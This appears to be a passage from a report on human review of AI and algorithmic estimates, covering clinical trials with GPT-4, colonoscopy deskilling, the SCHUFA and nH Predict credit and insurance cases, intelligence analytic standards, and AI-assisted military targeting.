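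GPT-4's answer to this case shows what the scoring could miss. It took no position on whether to give the anticoagulant and did not mention the patient's preferences. When it suggested a drug, it referred to the patient's stage II kidney disease, which appears nowhere in the case. The drugs it named were on the list of accepted answers, so the invented illness did not lower its score. In a real hospital, a false statement about a patient's kidneys could lead to the wrong dose.

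The researchers examined harm separately. Graders thought that 12.7% of the answers from physicians with GPT-4 had a medium or high likelihood of causing harm, compared with 14.3% of the answers from those without it. They rated the possible harm as severe in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. This is mildly reassuring, but the graders were rating written plans for imaginary encounters.

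### Deliberately wrong advice

Sánchez describes a randomised trial of how a language model's errors affect physicians' reasoning. The 44 physicians could consult the model on six cases. One group received its normal suggestions. For the other group, the researchers added clinically significant errors to the suggestions on three cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

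The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage. It also compared wrong advice with normal advice rather than with no advice, so if normal advice improves a physician's reasoning, part of the gap comes from that benefit. The model was seriously wrong in half the cases, making it much less reliable than one a hospital would want to use, although this might also have made the errors easier to notice.

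*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy well below its level without AI. Bad advice from people may be just as dangerous. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was presented as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A hospital that wants to reduce the harm should therefore compare the software's error rate with that of the colleagues its doctors would otherwise consult.

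Doctors may find it hard to learn from experience how often an AI tool is wrong, because they see one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor who dismisses a false alert can't tell from that case how many other alerts were false, or how many patients with sepsis never triggered one.

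Sokol and colleagues give another reason software may struggle with sepsis. Two patients can have identical readings at noon while one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A program that looks only at those readings will make the same prediction for both, but a nurse who has been with them all morning will know the difference. Developers can partly solve this by giving the program the earlier readings.

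### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

An aid that works well may still do harm if doctors lose the skills they need to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

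Software that highlights possible adenomas raises this percentage. Sánchez reports that in a randomised trial with 685 patients it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, mainly because doctors found more adenomas smaller than a centimetre. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had begun to use such software performed without it. According to Sánchez, they compared 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

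The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and patients in the later months may have differed from those in the earlier ones. For example, if doctors switched the software on more often for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The researchers adjusted for some differences and the association remained, but they could not rule out every such difference. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

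Even if the whole fall was due to lost skill, the software could still be worthwhile. Suppose it raises the detection rate by 14.4 points when it is on, as in the first trial, and regular use lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. Detection then rises overall if doctors use the software in more than about 29% of examinations. With the second trial's gain of 8.8 points, the threshold is about 41%. These figures are rough because the studies involved different doctors and patients. They suggest that lost skill matters most in hospitals where the software is often unavailable, and for doctors who later move to a hospital without it. Lost skill also makes it harder for a doctor to notice when the software has missed something, which these figures do not include.

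### Longer life or fewer side effects

Almost everyone wants a doctor to find a dangerous cancer, so the researchers who ran the trials of scans and colonoscopies could largely take the aim for granted. But patients with the same disease may reasonably want different things from treatment. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) includes patients' preferences in the reasoning a treatment plan requires, and says that researchers have done comparatively little to evaluate such reasoning.

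In an invented example, two women have the same advanced cancer. With a strong drug, each can expect to live 24 months, but with constant nausea and exhaustion. With a milder drug, each can expect 18 months and would feel fairly well. If a patient values a month with the severe side effects at w months of feeling well, the strong drug is worth 24 × w good months to her and the milder one is worth 18, so the strong drug is better for her if w is above 0.75.

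The first woman hates being ill and puts w at 0.6. The strong drug is then worth 14.4 good months to her, so she should take the milder one. The second puts w at 0.9, so the strong drug is worth 21.6 good months to her and she should take it. If a more accurate AI forecast showed that the strong drug gives 22 months instead of 24, the dividing line would move to about 0.82, but neither woman's choice would change. A marking scheme that counted only one drug as correct would penalise a doctor who treated both women well.

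A single number may not capture what a patient wants either. The first woman's daughter might be getting married in 20 months. The woman would still hate being ill, but she might choose the strong drug for a better chance of being at the wedding. Her doctor will learn this only if someone asks her, and her answer could change if the wedding is brought forward.

Preferences are easy to confuse with other facts about a patient's life. The treatment trial's paper gives the example of a 2-centimetre nodule that doctors find by chance in a hospital patient's lung. They might do a biopsy immediately if the patient is unlikely to come back, or schedule one for later if the health system can make sure she returns. They might choose a scan if she is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, or monitor the nodule if she has a limited life expectancy. A model could use records to estimate her life expectancy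 and the chance that she will return. But her reluctance is a preference, and it deserves weight even if most patients in her position would agree to the biopsy.

A trial could measure whether doctors and models respond to patients' preferences by using two versions of each case. The medical facts would be the same, but in one version the patient says she wants to live as long as possible, and in the other she says she wants to feel well for as long as she can. Graders would give points only if the recommendation changed when it should. A harder test would leave the preference out and give points for asking about it before recommending anything.

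## Credit scores and care refusals: when an estimate becomes the decision

The doctors in the GPT-4 trials could ignore the model without penalty. Many people who receive a machine's estimate at work are less free to ignore it. A loan officer may have little other information, and an insurer's reviewer may have a manager who compares her decisions with the estimate. Both still formally make the decision, so courts have had to consider whether the estimate was only analysis or had already determined the outcome.

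### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy people are. Its score is the probability that someone will, for example, repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA groups that person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the courts call OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions. On this account, SCHUFA supplied the analysis and left the judgement to the lender. The EU's later AI Act draws a similar distinction when it exempts some preparatory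 tasks from its strictest duties.

The argument mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Those safeguards include letting the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

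A German court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score already counted as an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges applied three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
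2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. It must affect the person significantly. This depended on what lenders did with the score, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a token human. If the refusal were the only decision, a bank could have a clerk sign every refusal and argue that the decision was partly human. The signature does not help SCHUFA, because the clerk had no part in calculating the score.

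However, the test has the odd consequence that SCHUFA's legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose scores fall below its cut-off, while another also looks at their payslips and refuses 60. SCHUFA does the same calculation for both, but only the first bank clearly draws strongly on the result. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

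### Who can explain the score

The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank could not give her one either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA arrives at a score.

The ruling made credit scoring of this kind unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden to determine whether German law provides one. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts that it does, because the German provision regulates how a score is used but not how it is calculated.

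The right to human intervention is also less useful when two companies share a decision. SCHUFA's employees can correct a wrong entry, but the bank decides whether to grant the loan, and its employees cannot see how SCHUFA produced the score. OQ may therefore find someone to check the analysis but no one who will reconsider whether to lend to her.

In a second case, the Court clarified what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. The Court ruled that she could demand an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ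 judgement on credit scoring*. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must allow her to understand and challenge the decision.

A company can no longer refuse to explain a credit score simply by citing trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ. If it believes an explanation would reveal a secret, it must inform an authority or court, which will weigh the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

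Suppose CK learns that the agency treated a former address as a sign of risk. She can correct the information by showing that she never lived there, or challenge the analysis by arguing that addresses predict very little. But she could not learn from an account of the score why the operator was unwilling to risk €10 a month. That depends on how the operator weighs an unpaid bill against a lost customer, a judgement only the operator can explain.

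### Gene Lokken's nursing care

American patients have sued over a similar issue, claiming breach of contract. UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. In 2020 it bought naviHealth, which developed a tool called nH Predict. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families say they believe the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then estimates how long the patient will need care and sets a target discharge date.

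Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, he was at first so weak that he entered a nursing home as a hospice resident, but he began to improve after a month. In late June his doctor cleared him to start putting weight on the leg in physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from July 1 until July 20, when it told him more days in the nursing home were "not medically necessary".

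His family appealed, but UnitedHealth rejected the appeal on the grounds that he could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. According to the complaint, this went against his physical therapist's notes, which recorded weakness and reduced movement. The family allege that they then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023, which would come to roughly $150,000.

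If the plaintiffs are right, nH Predict produced a discharge date, an employee reviewed the case against it, a doctor at most gave formal approval, and the company sent the refusal. But their account of Lokken's case does not include the tool's estimate for him or identify the employee or the doctor. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that it covered his care from July 1 to July 20, that he had physical therapy in early July and that appeals were submitted on his behalf, but it denies that it failed to review his records. The lawsuit still has to establish how the company reached its decision.

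Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, says she asked after each refusal which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and UnitedHealth would not tell her. Her case also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a refusal was wrong. Her doctor had recommended about three months of care after leg surgery. UnitedHealth stopped paying after about two weeks, and an independent review organisation overturned that refusal. UnitedHealth refused again, and in October 2023 the same organisation agreed with the company, although Kell still could not walk.

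### The alleged 1% target

Citing reporting by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told employees to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from it. UnitedHealth denies both allegations.

How strict such a target would be depends on how the company measured it. For a single patient with an estimated stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so an employee could not allow even one extra day. If the target applied to the average of 50 such patients, she would have 10 extra days to share among them. She could give all 10 to one patient who was recovering slowly, but a second slow patient would put her over the limit unless someone else went home early.

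UnitedHealth replies that the tool does not make the decisions. A spokesman told Brown (2023), a legal reporter, that it was a guide to the help patients might need and that coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's quotes a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, as saying that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. Humana, defending a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, likewise states in its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) that physicians make each refusal individually.

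These replies contradict the plaintiffs less than they seem to. Even if a physician signed every refusal and cited the correct criteria, the estimate could still determine when a file reached her and how much trouble she would face for extending the stay. The plaintiffs make roughly this argument in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), contending that the tool's outputs are called recommendations but in practice determine coverage.

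The numbers in the complaint are weaker evidence than they look. The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate because more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the appealed refusals may not be typical of the rest. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually gives in when an appeal reaches a judge. If so, some reversals show only that the company did not think the case worth fighting. The 0.2% figure comes from a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which are a different kind of insurance.

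A better clue is how often UnitedHealth refused care after a hospital stay. According to the plaintiffs' motion, a Senate investigation found that the refusal rate rose from 8.7% in 2019, when the company began using naviHealth, to 22.7% in 2022. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes in policy or in the requests themselves could also have caused it, and the figures don't show whether doctors or the estimate drove the additional refusals.

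### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. His reason, quoted in the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, was that the court "need only review insurance documents" to resolve those two. The plaintiffs say these documents promised that medical professionals would decide each case individually. The court therefore has to determine who really made the decisions, but not whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

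UnitedHealth holds most of the evidence about this, including any records of employees it disciplined for departing from the estimate. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes a March 9, 2026 order requiring the company to hand over a wide range of documents. Becker's reports that these include its policies on such claims since January 2017. The magistrate judge's *Scheduling Order* of September 1 (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their expert witnesses. As of September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action or ruled on whether the estimates determined the refusals.

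### How approval loses its content

Whatever the court finds about UnitedHealth, a company can remove most of the content from human approval without forbidding anyone to disagree. Suppose a reviewer thinks that wrongly refusing care and wrongly paying for it are equally bad, and gives each mistake a cost of 10 units. Overriding the estimate costs her a further c units in paperwork and trouble with her manager. If p is the probability that the estimate is wrong, she will override it when

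10p − 10(1 − p) > c, or p > 0.5 + c/20

If there is no penalty for disagreeing, she overrides the estimate whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty is 2 units, she has to be more than 60% sure it is wrong, and if it is 8, more than 90% sure. Above 10 units, she will approve a refusal that she knows is wrong.

Lack of time can have the same effect even if the reviewer faces no penalty for disagreeing. Suppose the estimate is wrong for one patient in five, and she could identify those patients by reading their files. If she has no time to read them, all she knows is that each estimate has a 20% chance of being wrong. Her best policy is then to approve every refusal, including the one in five that are wrong.

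This differs from automation bias, because a reviewer who fears for her job may check carefully, find the mistake and approve it anyway. Training her to be more sceptical of software will not help, because she already doubts it. Her employer would have to give her more time or make it safer to disagree.

Even sensible rules can make it harder to disagree with an estimate. Requiring a written reason for each override might help in a bail court, but if an insurer's reviewers are already reluctant to override, the same rule could discourage them from correcting mistakes.

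### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame, but an indicator in the control room had led them to believe that an open valve was closed.

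An insurer's doctor could end up taking the blame for a wrong refusal. If she has a few minutes for each file and a target to meet, the people who set her target and workload have more influence over the result than she does. But she signs the refusal, so "physicians decide" is a convenient defence for the company. No doctor has taken the blame in the Lokken case, where the patients sued the companies, and Kell could not even find out the doctor's name. In the SCHUFA case nobody took the blame, because the agency and the lender could each say the other was responsible.

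Kentucky's bail judges seem to have had the opposite experience, because they could cite an official recommendation if a release went badly. A reviewer whose job is to catch the tool's mistakes has no such excuse, even if she had no realistic chance of catching them.

Excusing every reviewer for this reason would be a mistake, because reviewers would then have less incentive to check anything. A fairer rule would hold each reviewer responsible to the extent that she had the time, information and freedom to disagree, and hold the managers who set those conditions responsible for the rest. Applying this rule requires evidence about what reviewers actually do.

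### Testing whether human review is real

The most obvious evidence is the override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that reviewers reject. The finding that banks refused almost everyone with a low SCHUFA score was evidence of this kind. But the override rate would also be low if the machine were almost always right. If 2% of proposed refusals are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides only 2% of them. A high rate doesn't prove careful review either, because the overrides may be random, and a company that expects an inspection could tell its staff to override more often.

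Comparing overrides with mistaken refusals is more informative. Suppose independent doctors re-examine 1,000 proposed refusals and conclude that 100 were wrong. The table shows two invented reviewers who each override 78 of the 1,000.

| Reviewer | Overrides among 100 wrong refusals | Overrides among 900 correct refusals | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 60 | 18 | 7.8% |
| Overrides at random | about 8 | about 70 | 7.8% |

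Unlike the override rate, the comparison can distinguish the two. The independent doctors need to examine a random sample of cases, including refusals that nobody appealed, or the result will have the same weakness as the plaintiffs' 90% figure. Doctors disagree about how much care a patient needs, as Kell's appeals show, so the count of wrong refusals will be uncertain.

Time per case is better at exposing a cursory review than at confirming a careful one. If a typical file takes 20 minutes to read and a reviewer approves 80 in an eight-hour day, she averages six minutes on each and cannot have read most of them. If she spends half an hour on each, she may have been reading carefully or filling in forms. Averages can also mislead because easy cases need less time than hard ones, so an inspector should look at the time spent on the hard cases.

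A reviewer also needs information that the machine did not use or may have misread. A loan officer who sees only a score can accept or reject it but has no way to check it. In Lokken's case, the therapist's notes were the kind of evidence that might have justified a longer stay. Logs can record whether a reviewer opened such notes, but not whether she read them or would have acted on them.

One way around this is to have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the estimate, much as the radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study read scans without seeing the software's results. If reviewers often recommend more care at first and then switch to the estimate, an inspector can check whether the switches corrected mistakes or introduced them. This takes as much work as deciding without the tool, so a company would probably do it only for a sample of cases. Reviewers may also work more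 carefully on cases they know are in the sample.

A company could instead add deliberately wrong estimates to the reviewers' queue and stop any resulting refusal before it reached a patient. This would directly measure how many errors reviewers catch, if the planted errors resemble real ones. Reviewers would too easily spot an estimate of two days for a patient who obviously needs two months.

None of these tests shows why a reviewer let a mistake through. To find out, an inspector would need to check bonus schemes, performance targets and disciplinary records for what happens to reviewers who disagree with the tool. Managers can also apply pressure in conversation, which leaves no documents. The inspector could then compare the same reviewers' overrides before and after the company introduced a target. If the reviewers started approving refusals they would previously have rejected, and neither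 the patients nor the tool had changed, the target would be the likely cause.

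## Intelligence reports and military targets: from collected data to the order to strike

In the SCHUFA and UnitedHealth cases, courts had to work out afterwards who had supplied the analysis and who had made the decision. American intelligence analysts have to mark part of the line between analysis and decision in every report they write. That line matters most when a report describes a possible target, because the decision that follows may be to kill someone.

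### Information, assumptions and judgments

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish the intelligence they received from their own assumptions and judgments. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion that an analyst draws from the intelligence, the analysis and the assumptions.

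The directive uses "judgment" for a conclusion about the world, such as that a factory is making weapons. This report calls such a conclusion "analysis" in the other cases. The president or another official decides what to do about the factory, and the directive forbids analysts to let a preference for a particular policy influence their conclusions. The Red Book committee wanted the same restraint from people who assess chemicals.

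Suppose an analyst has satellite photographs of tanker trucks entering a chemical plant at night. The photographs are information. She assumes that the plant has no civilian orders to fill, and concludes that it is probably making a nerve agent. Because her argument depends on the assumption, she should state it and explain what would follow if it were false. Then, if a colleague later finds a fertiliser contract, readers can see that her conclusion has lost much of its support. Where appropriate, she should also name signs that would change her mind, such as a lack of protective equipment at the plant.

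The rule grew out of two intelligence failures, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The National Intelligence University lists that estimate among those that expressed confidence without explaining it. Congress then passed an intelligence reform law in 2004. According to the Belfer Center (2024), the law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to ensure that finished reports are objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Directive 203 followed in 2007.

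### Likelihood and confidence

To say how probable something is, analysts must use one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
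| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Fixed ranges prevent one reader from taking "likely" to mean 60% and another from taking it to mean 95%, but they also discard information. Suppose an ambassador would evacuate her embassy if the probability of an attack exceeded 70%. If the report calls an attack "likely", she cannot tell whether the analyst's estimate is 60% or 78%, so she does not know whether to evacuate. Jeffrey advised scientists to report a probability and let others act on it, which would favour printing the number. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976.

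Confidence describes how good the basis for an estimate is, including the quantity and quality of the sources, while likelihood describes how probable the event is. An analyst may be highly confident that the chance of an event is about even, as with the toss of a fair coin. The directive does not allow analysts to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could easily take "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is almost certain.

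The expected-payoff rule uses only the probability, but confidence in that probability helps in deciding whether to wait. Suppose two reports each put the probability that a warehouse holds missiles at 60%, and a commander would attack only if it were at least 75%. One report rests on months of varied evidence, so another day of surveillance would hardly change the estimate. The other rests on a single informant, whose story analysts can check by tomorrow. There is a 60% chance that the check will support his story and raise the probability to 90%, and a 40% chance that it will undermine his story and lower the probability to 15%. The commander should not attack today in either case, but he has much more to gain by waiting a day if the evidence comes from the informant.

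### What British officials wanted to know about AI

The UK's rules have a similar history. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements about Iraqi weapons had not reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. The government then created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets common standards for analysts, including a scale of probability terms.

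In 2023 two UK intelligence bodies, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to study how findings from AI should reach ministers and senior officials. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes seven months of research, which included interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. The researchers also put 16 senior officials through a simulated election-security crisis and gave them invented results from a plausible machine-learning system.

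The officials examined the AI's findings much more critically than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted it more to detect that something had happened than to determine why. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on them without corroboration from sources they could interpret. Their knowledge of AI varied widely, and those who knew about it led the discussion. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

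Hughes and colleagues recommend reducing technical detail as a finding moves up the chain. An analyst would see error rates and the origin of the training data. She would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would influence the probability and confidence terms in the report. Ministers would get a report that non-specialists can understand, with technical annexes on request.

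This spares ministers a lot of reading, but a single rating can hide a choice that depends on values. Suppose two programs search 1,000 social media accounts for the 100 that a foreign government controls. One finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 10 others. The other finds 90 and wrongly flags 40. Each makes 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate. A minister who plans to accuse the account holders publicly should prefer the program that flags fewer innocent people, while one choosing accounts to investigate should probably prefer the program that misses fewer. An analyst who reports only the accuracy, or an overall rating based on it, hides this difference from both ministers.

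The study also recommends:

- standard terms for the limits of AI findings, and guidance on when a report should mention AI at all
- a review of analysts' training needs, and basic briefings on AI for decision-makers and their staff
- short, optional briefings by experts just before high-stakes meetings
- formal accreditation of the AI systems that analysts use

Hughes and colleagues think some uses of AI don't need a label. If an analyst used AI only to double-check a source, mentioning it might confuse readers or make them give the AI's role too much weight. But officials can't apply their extra scrutiny to findings they don't know came from AI, so leaving out the label puts more responsibility on the analyst.

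The analyst may also miss the most important error, the omission of relevant material, because she can question a report the program shows her but not one it filtered out. Hughes and colleagues warn that a program that sorts incoming material may keep searching the same part of it and ignore the rest. Without AI, however, analysts would miss even more, because they cannot read everything their agencies collect. Hughes and colleagues therefore conclude that ignoring a useful AI tool could breach the British standard that analysis should be comprehensive.

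The officials showed this caution in only one simulated crisis, and Hughes and colleagues note that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. A minister who has received good AI findings for two years may stop asking for corroboration.

### Labels and the right to reject a finding

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, has since set a broader labelling rule for US agencies. They must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, but may leave out the label for operational or security reasons. Staff remain accountable for the conclusions and decisions they reach with AI, and they must be able to challenge its findings and reject them when appropriate. The directive also says AI should be designed to let analysts follow Directive 203 where it applies. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils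 New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that a separate ODNI standard from December 2024 covers open-source material and generative AI tools.

People who have the right to reject a finding do not always have the time or evidence to do so, as the insurance reviewers' position shows. Directive 505 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to audit their AI systems and keep their outputs traceable to the underlying data as far as practicable. It also allows agencies to waive minimum risk-management practices if they report each waiver within three days.

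*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), divides intelligence questions into puzzles, which have answers that analysts can check, and mysteries, which do not. Locating an enemy's tanks is a puzzle, while predicting a country's foreign policy ten years ahead is a mystery. Dstl found it easier to design AI for structured methods than for the intuition of experienced analysts. Finding a military target is mostly a puzzle, but deciding whether to attack it also requires judgement.

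### From sensor data to an order

In simplified terms, an army selects a target in five steps. Software can help with every step, but each also requires human judgement.

| Step | What software can supply | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Images, intercepted calls, phone locations | Where to look and what to keep |
| Identification | The probability that a vehicle is a rocket launcher | How much certainty to require |
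| Nomination | A ranked list of targets | Which targets matter most and where the list should end |
| Legal and proportionality assessment | An estimate of the harm to civilians | Whether that harm would be excessive |
| Approval | A summary and a proposed attack | Whether to attack, and who answers for it |

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians. It also forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Estimating that a strike would kill four civilians is analysis, but deciding whether four deaths are excessive requires a judgement about how much the attack would achieve and how to weigh that against the deaths.

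A commander could set a limit in advance, such as no more than four expected civilian deaths, and have software apply it. This would be consistent, but it would allow as many deaths in an attack on a single sentry as in an attack on a missile battery. The law requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage for each attack, so the limit can rule out some strikes but cannot show that the rest are lawful.

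Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, processes intelligence. It combines data from satellites, radar and other sources, and can alert users when it detects something they have asked about. Such a system takes over analytical work without necessarily replacing anyone's judgement about a strike. A system that nominates targets, they argue, lets people hand over the much weightier task of choosing who might die. They add that both kinds of system can make exactly the same errors, but a wrong identification does more damage when it is presented as a proposal to attack.

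### Lavender and the length of the list

The best-known system for nominating people as targets is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used in Gaza. According to Wood and colleagues, it gives each person a risk score based on data such as phone call patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, then flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. A related system, Gospel, looks for buildings, tunnels and other structures. Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, so outsiders cannot check how well the scores work. One reason to doubt the scores is that civilians who flee the fighting also change address often.

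Suppose, with invented numbers, that a similar system scores a million adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters. With a low cut-off, it flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians, or 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians. More than half the people on the list are civilians, even though the system clears 99% of civilians. With a higher cut-off, it flags 60% of the fighters and 0.1% of the civilians, or 6,000 fighters and 990 civilians.

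Raising the cut-off therefore removes 8,910 civilians from the list but also leaves 3,000 more fighters off it. Before any officer has looked at a name, whoever sets the cut-off has decided how many civilians to put at risk for each additional fighter on the list.

According to early reports, Israeli officers had only seconds to approve each target. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that those reports were probably incorrect. Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel says that a person must approve every lethal or destructive action, and has likened its software to a glorified Excel sheet.

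If Kahn and colleagues are right, anyone investigating a wrongful death should look first at the threshold and the commanders who chose it. But a May 2024 UK government paper on decisions by people and machines acknowledges that it is unclear who is responsible for a model's errors, so the blame could fall on the officer closest to the strike.

### Maven and the war against Iran

The main American system, the Maven Smart System, uses image recognition and combines data from many sources to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a US Army unit using it needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war.

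US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from March 2026, write that Maven delivered information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They consider it a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

These figures describe speed and staffing, not how often the identifications were right or how many civilians died. Cutting a cell from 2,000 people to 20 may do no harm if most of them were copying coordinates between computers. But some of them may have noticed mistakes, and an army would need to know how often they did to judge the effect of the cut.

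### The West Point experiment

Researchers can test whether officers would notice a machine's mistakes. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to an online experiment, and 236 completed it. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy.

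After five practice pictures, each cadet classified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most cases the cadet then received advice and could change her answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether its source had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The new study compares the cadets with the 702 of those adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier pictures for which people received advice from the supposed AI.

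| Outcome | Cadets (516 trials) | Public (1,592 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
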